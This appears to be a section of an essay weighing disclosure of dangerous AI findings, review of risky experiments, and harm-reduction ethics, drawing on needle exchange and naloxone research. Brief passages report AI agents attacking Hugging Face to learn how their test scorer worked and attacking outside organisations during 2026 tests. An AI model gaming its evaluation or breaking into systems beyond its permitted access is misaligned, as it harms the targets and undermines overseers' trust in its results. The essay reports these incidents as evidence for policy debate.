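In 2011, Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The AI safety company Conjecture points out that people use the short form "infohazard" both for information that hurts the person who hears it and for information that makes a collective disaster more likely if it spreads. This section uses the second sense. Conjecture's policy covers ideas that would speed up the development of artificial general intelligence.

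Someone with information about a dangerous capability can publish everything, publish after a delay, or publish the conclusion and give the details only to vetted people. The Microsoft-led team that redesigned toxins chose the third option for its sensitive data.

In an invented example, ten attackers already know a way past a model's safeguards, and 500 would use it if someone posted it online. The developer fixes a publicly posted flaw in 3 days and a privately reported one in 30. Posting immediately allows 500 × 3 = 1,500 attacker-days of misuse, while reporting privately allows 10 × 30 = 300. If the developer ignores the private report and the researcher posts the method after 90 days, the total is 10 × 90 + 500 × 3 = 2,400. The researcher should therefore wait if the chance that the developer will act is more than about 43 per cent. SpaceXAI's record gives researchers a reason to doubt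 that it would act. A permanent non-disclosure agreement removes the deadline, which takes much of the pressure off a slow developer.

A 90-day delay before publication is useful when a fix exists. It does little to help defenders with biological dangers or with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Tiered access is more sensible in those cases, but someone then has to decide who counts as a defender.

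### Publishing what models can do

A finding that a model is good at planning or hacking differs from a recipe because no fix could make the finding safe to publish. Supporters of publishing such findings argued in 2023 that companies that underestimate their models spend too little on security and trust tests that the models can recognize as tests. They also argued that governments react mainly to evidence of what AI can do, and that published results mostly inform people outside the field's leading edge, since those advancing AI already have a good sense of what models can do.

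These supporters accept that publication may attract investment and speed AI up. But they argue that early investment uses up the easy improvements and so slows progress later, when time for safety work will be more valuable. One supporter made what they called a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms. Little evidence exists to test this estimate. Some people think the published tests of GPT-4 helped inspire AutoGPT, an early program that let a model work through a task by itself. Other developers were already building similar tools, so any acceleration was probably a matter of weeks.

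The 2023 case included a prediction that agents would work in steps people could follow, and would become very useful before they began seriously gaming their goals. That prediction has held up badly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how their test's scorer worked. The attack arguably strengthens the argument about informing companies and governments, which does not depend on the prediction.

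By November 2026 there was a sharper objection to open discussion. A speculation about how to build more capable AI is worth posting only if it is right and influential, which is also when it could do harm. People often post such speculations on the assumption that they are wrong or that nobody will act on them, but then there is no reason to post them. Future models may also be able to search the whole internet for useful ideas that people have overlooked, so obscurity will protect old posts less and less.

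Taken to its conclusion, this would mean safety researchers keep nearly everything to themselves, as a few have urged. But Herd writes in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that the better someone understands how advanced AI might work, the less likely they are to discuss it, so debates about strategy become abstract and confused. As a compromise, a contributor to *How to talk about reasons why AGI might not be near* suggests privately sharing lists of what current AI lacks with a few trusted people. That keeps the ideas from spreading but leaves out most of the people who might notice a mistake.

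The case for openness is stronger for evidence about risk than for ideas for building AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they mostly learn from what others publish. Openness also lets scientists outside the industry judge the evidence, and makes it easier to spot an investigator who is too friendly to the company. She concedes that her own team did not publish the prompts it gave to its AI agents.

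Publication can also do harm by reassuring people. O'Brien, who now thinks *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic about data filtering, hopes to use the paper as a case study in how well-meant safety research can do more harm than good. The paper gave attackers little help, but a company might filter its training data, cite the result and release a model it would otherwise have kept closed.

### Review before the experiment

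American virus research has a longer history of deciding these questions in advance, but the government tried to control publication of the 2011 bird flu experiments after scientists had already done them. A government advisory board asked two journals to leave out details that might help someone repeat the work. The board changed its mind the next year after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers.

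Later US policy regulated research earlier, at the funding stage. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and required the Department of Health and Human Services to review such work before an agency could fund it. Few projects reached the reviewers, and critics complained that the process was secret. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. He also ended funding for it in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

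AI has no equivalent of the virus reviews. Governments examine finished models shortly before release, if the developer agrees, but nobody outside a company has to approve an experiment that makes a model more dangerous. OpenAI, for example, did not need government consent for its worst-case training of gpt-oss. The White House's unpublished method for assessing models has drawn the same complaint about secrecy as the virus reviews.

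The American system for overseeing virus research would be difficult to copy for AI, because it relies mainly on federal funding and AI companies mostly pay for their own research. The 2025 order acknowledged a similar gap in biology and called for a strategy to cover privately funded work. Reviewers would also need to know which experiments to examine, but Chan and colleagues write that developers and policymakers have no clear, consistently applied boundaries for which biological capabilities in AI are most dangerous.

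A narrow rule might still work. It could require outside review before a developer trains an unreleased model to be better at making pathogens or attacking networks, and exempt tests of what finished models can already do. The review would have to be quick, because open models trail closed ones so closely that a six-month review could end after the dangerous capability was publicly available.

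## The ethical assumptions of each side

Much of the dispute between capability restriction and harm reduction is about facts, such as how quickly open models catch up, but part of it would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Reviewers who knew all the facts about a proposed experiment would still have to decide whether the knowledge it might produce justified the risk to people outside the laboratory.

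*Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction* (MacCoun, 2012) separates factual from moral objections to needle exchange with three questions. Would opponents still object if new evidence showed that needle exchange reduced total harm? If so, would they object even if drug use did not rise? If so, would they oppose drug use even if it were completely harmless? Someone who answers no to the first question has a factual objection, and someone who answers yes to all three objects to drug use itself. The same questions can be put to people who object to relying on defences against AI, if "drug use" is replaced with "building more powerful models".

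### Whether making a practice safer endorses it

While running for president in 2000, George W. Bush said that needle exchange programmes "signal nothing but abdication". Advocates often reply that harm reduction is morally neutral, because it prevents disease without taking a view of drug use. The philosopher John Kleinig supports harm reduction but rejects this reply. In *The Ethics of Harm Reduction* (2008), he points out that advocates think reducing harm is good and have to choose which harms to count.

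Kleinig's example is a 2002 report for the Australian government, which justified needle programmes by comparing their cost with the cost of treating AIDS and hepatitis C. The argument worked politically, but it left out the suffering of drug users and gave the government no reason to pay for anything beyond preventing expensive infections. Kleinig thinks advocates should make a moral case and answer the charge that harm reduction sends a mixed message. In his account, harm reduction is distinctive because people don't have to give up the risky behaviour to receive help.

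Philosophers distinguish several kinds of complicity in someone else's wrongdoing. A person enables a wrong by doing something without which it would not have happened as it did, facilitates it by making it more likely, and condones it by treating it as acceptable. Someone who hands out clean needles need not do any of these, since most of the recipients would have injected anyway. In *Catholic Participation in Needle- and Syringe-Exchange Programs for Injection-Drug Users*, the Franciscan ethicist Daniel Sulmasy similarly concludes from the Catholic doctrine of cooperation in wrongdoing that a church that sponsors such a programme is not cooperating illicitly in drug abuse. He also asks whether the doctrine is the right one to apply if dependence is a disease.

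Misuse of AI mostly injures people other than the user, which makes most downstream defences less objectionable than harm reduction in drug policy. A needle exchange gives needles to drug users, whereas a DNA supplier that screens its orders gives attackers nothing and protects innocent people. Publishing an open-weight model is different because it gives attackers a tool.

The charge of complicity is more serious for people who help developers. Suppose a researcher believes that a company is wrong to train a much stronger model, and the company offers her a job building a monitor for it. If the company would train the model anyway, her position is much like a needle exchange worker's, but if it would go ahead only with a monitor, she enables the training. Which is true is a question of fact. But even if everyone agreed that the company would go ahead without her and that her monitor would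 halve the risk, some people would still refuse the job because they would not lend their skill and reputation to the project. Sulmasy's point about disease doesn't excuse the company, because it is not ill and can choose to stop.

MacCoun also looked for a case in which people who usually favour harm reduction would reject it. He asked 58 mostly liberal graduate students at Berkeley about either heroin or female genital circumcision. An Italian doctor had proposed replacing circumcision with a symbolic procedure, under anaesthetic, that drew a drop or two of blood. Students asked about heroin preferred providing clean needles to trying to stop its use, but those asked about circumcision would rather try to stop the practice than offer the milder procedure, even though girls would have been the main beneficiaries of that procedure. Moral outrage explained the difference better than the students'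 judgements of harm did. The study was small and its participants were an unusual group, but it suggests that few people would accept every available means of reducing harm.

Moral opposition can also depend on the facts. Researchers who surveyed more than 1,000 Americans reported in Scientific American that some people object to an activity because of the harm it causes, and can find it more acceptable when it is made safer. Someone who opposes powerful AI because of the danger of a pandemic might therefore change their mind if defences improved. Someone who thinks no company has the right to build machines that could replace human beings would probably answer yes to all three of MacCoun's questions.

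### Whether defences encourage recklessness

Moral hazard is a term from insurance for taking more risks because one is protected, as drivers of safer cars do. The overdose medicine naloxone is a closer comparison, and researchers have argued for years about whether it makes people use more opioids.

Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The moral hazard of life-saving innovations*, found such an effect in the United States. After states made naloxone easier to get, opioid-related emergency visits and thefts rose, and deaths did not fall overall. A passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Should Doctors Use Naloxone Even If It Doesn't Save Lives?* gives a 14 per cent rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest. Doleac and Mukherjee inferred that people used more opioids because naloxone had made them safer to use.

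The economist Sergey Alexeev (2026) later re-examined the published version of the study and reports that he could not verify where its Google search data came from, that it misdated some laws, and that its statistical tests were invalid. When he corrected these problems, easier access to naloxone did not increase emergency admissions. He told Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction, that the result was "a very precise zero" (*Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*).

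Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, a systematic review of seven studies with 2,578 participants in take-home naloxone programmes. None of the five studies that measured heroin use found an increase. Studies of participants cannot show whether other people took more risks because naloxone was widely available, but Alexeev's analysis of whole states partly addresses that question. The evidence is against a large effect, at least for naloxone.

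Kleinig observes that defenders of harm reduction generally concede that a significant rise in the behaviour would count against a programme even if total harm fell. This would make little sense if they cared only about total harm. A comparable case in AI would be a defence programme that reduced the damage from misuse but led companies to build stronger models much faster. Someone who cares only about total harm would approve if the total still fell after counting the danger from faster building, but someone who thinks building such models is wrong would object regardless.

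The naloxone results cannot show how AI companies will behave, because developers are not dependent on a drug and other people bear much of the risk they take. In a theoretical model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms race to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If that is right, a defence that lowered the shared risk could sustain a race that would otherwise have ended. The result follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence about real companies.

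Evidence from companies would have to separate moral hazard from competition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants in a race chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and moved them ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. As the title indicates, falling behind led people to make unsafe choices. A developer that speeds up after a new defence appears may likewise be responding to a rival. In the experiment, the setback fell on the player who took the risk, so the results do not show how people behave when strangers would suffer the damage.

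A better test would compare biology with cybersecurity. Suppose DNA suppliers adopt much better screening and nothing similar happens in cybersecurity. If developers then loosen their biology safeguards but not their hacking safeguards, while facing the same rivals in both, confidence in the screening is a likely cause. Internal documents citing the screening as a reason would be stronger evidence. Some loosening might be justified, but loosening that removed more protection than the screening added would be harmful moral hazard.

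The Incidental Economist assumes for the sake of argument that naloxone creates moral hazard, and asks what a doctor should then do. A doctor treating someone who has stopped breathing has a duty to that patient, whatever effect the drug's availability has on other people. A government setting policy for everyone may have to weigh the effect on later users. A hospital's security team and the officials who fund AI defences could disagree in the same way while accepting the same evidence.

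### Risks to people who have not agreed to them

Much of the ethical case for harm reduction in drug policy depends on governments' usual reluctance to stop adults from risking their own lives. Kleinig says the position changes when bystanders are in danger. New York restaurants first asked diners not to smoke, then had to provide separate areas, and eventually had to ban smoking. The ban succeeded as the argument moved from other diners' comfort to their health and that of staff, who had less choice about where they worked. By this standard, compulsory restrictions on AI are easier to justify than a ban on drugs, since nearly all the victims of an AI-assisted attack would be bystanders.

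The standard also applies to laboratories that explore dangerous capabilities. None of the organisations that AI agents attacked during tests in 2026 had agreed to take part. But requiring everyone's consent would rule out too much, including driving, which puts pedestrians at risk without their consent. A weaker requirement is that the people exposed to a risk should end up safer than they would otherwise have been.

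Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model to design a pathogen so that the laboratory can develop a vaccine. The experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak that kills 8 million people, or one person in a thousand worldwide. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone else will release a similar pathogen, which the vaccine would stop. The experiment adds 1 in 10 million to each person's risk of death, and the vaccine removes 1 in a million. If the vaccine would reach everyone, each person has a reason to accept the experiment, even though nobody has asked for their consent.

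Now suppose that the vaccine would reach only one person in five. The experiment would still prevent more deaths on average than it caused, 1,600 compared with 800, but four fifths of the world's people would bear extra risk and get no benefit. Two people could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether to run the experiment. Someone who adds up expected deaths would go ahead, while someone who thinks a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it would refuse or insist on sharing the vaccine first.

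Restriction also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. A company that withholds a virology model may delay a treatment, and the patients who die waiting have no more say than the victims of a laboratory leak. Many people consider causing a death worse than failing to prevent one, and they will hold the laboratory to a stricter standard than the company. Someone who rejects that view will see both the laboratory's decision and the company's as choices about who dies.

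Kleinig also says that people affected by a social decision should generally have some say in it, and asks whether that includes people who are dependent on drugs. AI companies have mostly made such decisions themselves. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless they were adequately mitigated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that companies have increasingly defined their thresholds by model capabilities, and that it is unclear whether these keep the risk to an acceptable level. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, not how likely it is to kill anyone, so the public cannot tell how much risk a company has accepted for them. Even if a company picked the level of risk that the public would have chosen, people could reasonably object that the choice was not the company's to make.

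### Who loses access and who gains control

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued against licensing advanced models. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm. A regulator that demanded such a guarantee would therefore have to limit the public to a narrow service built on the model. The developer's employees would keep access to the full model, which they could retrain, study and use to build better ones.

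Howard expects this advantage to grow as the models become more powerful. Newcomers would need permission to match the leading companies, and a licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world. People who wanted power would try to get jobs at the companies or on the board, and others would steal the models. Eventually, only the very rich and the unscrupulous would have full access, and they "could become more powerful than any state".

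Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That is hard to defend now that agents have attacked outside systems during development and testing. But his argument about power doesn't depend on this claim. It would apply even if restriction prevented all misuse, because the people who controlled the models would then face even less competition.

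Surveillance is a related concern, since enforcing a limit on a fixed level of capability would mean watching more people as that capability got cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues say such limits might someday reach individual citizens, and consider this impractical and undesirable. Howard cites Yo Shavit, a policy expert who has studied how computer chips could monitor AI training. Shavit wrote that enforcing such rules exhaustively would mean policing people's use of their personal computers, and called this "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Toner says some members of the AI safety coalition have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution. She advises people who want only a short delay not to sound as if they support it.

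Kapoor and Narayanan worry that such powers would become permanent. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that later technologies with both harmful and beneficial uses would prompt similar demands, so governments would keep gaining control over what people can build and publish. They acknowledge that Americans have sometimes accepted more government power because of a new technology, as when the FBI expanded its surveillance in response to terrorists' use of dynamite.

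Supporters of restriction can reply that open access also concentrates power, because people who already have the most resources gain the most from it. Howard himself lists advantages that don't depend on licensing, such as Google having more data than anyone else and making its own AI chips. Suppose a corporation with 10,000 chips and a volunteer group with 10 both download a model that doubles the value of each chip's work. The corporation is still a thousand times as strong, and the absolute gap between them has doubled. The release weakens the model's developer relative to both, but it doesn't make the two downloaders more equal. Open access also makes the model available to governments that want to spy on their citizens.

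Howard answers that most people are not malicious, and that many experts with full access would find and counter threats better than a few company employees. This argument depends on defenders being able to act on what they find, and the evidence for that is stronger for software than for pathogens. Bernardi and colleagues agree that openness spreads decision-making power, but note that people have used open models to make sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse. The victims lost some of their own freedom.

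The hardest case is a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen and runs on a gaming laptop. Suppose everyone agreed that inspecting all such laptops would prevent most attacks, and that officials would never abuse the power. Some people would still object, because a person who needs an official's permission is less free even if the official always grants it. Others would say that the freedom to run a program never included the freedom to endanger other people. Better evidence that the inspectors were honest would reassure only the people who feared abuse.

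### One mistake that nobody can undo

Someone who reasons by expected harm multiplies the probability of each outcome by how bad it is, and chooses the option with the lowest total. A precautionary approach gives extra weight to avoiding irreversible disasters, even when there is little evidence about how likely they are. Expected-harm reasoning favours developers less than people often assume when they associate it with building faster and precaution with restriction.

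Suppose releasing a model would bring 1,000 units of benefit and a catastrophe would cause a million units of harm. Half of the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, and the other half put it at 1 in 100. The optimists expect 10 units of harm and would release the model, while the pessimists expect 10,000 and would not. A decision-maker who trusts both groups equally should use the average probability, about 1 in 200, which gives roughly 5,000 units of expected harm. Nearly all of that comes from the pessimists' estimate. To justify the release, the decision-maker would need a reason to give the pessimists less than about a tenth of the weight.

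If everyone agreed with the optimists, the expected-harm approach would favour release, but a precautionary person might still refuse. A society that accepted a 1 in 100,000 risk 10,000 times would have about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and people killed in a catastrophe would not enjoy the benefits of later releases. The million units of harm assigned to a catastrophe are supposed to include that loss. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether any finite number can represent the end of everything people value.

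Restriction can also do permanent damage, which complicates the case for precaution. Howard warns that the effects of regulating model development may be impossible to undo. A government that gained control of all advanced AI might never give it up. A rule against risking any irreversible disaster would therefore forbid both releasing a potentially dangerous model and creating an authority to stop its release. Supporters of restriction have to argue that extinction is either worse than tyranny or more likely. It is easier to argue that extinction is worse, since people have sometimes overthrown tyrants, but that does not show that extinction is more likely.

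The two approaches also disagree about who has to supply the evidence, which matters because that side will usually lose when the evidence is weak. Kapoor and Narayanan put most of the burden on whoever wants to restrict an activity before it has done any harm, though they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. People who fear losing control of AI often expect developers to show that a system is safe before they build it.

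Both sides can accept a short delay, since the developer can still release the model afterwards. They would disagree again if the delay ended and nobody had learned how dangerous the model is. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's standard, a government would need a new justification to keep the restriction. Under the stricter form of precaution, the developer would have to keep waiting, and everyone the model might have helped would go without it.
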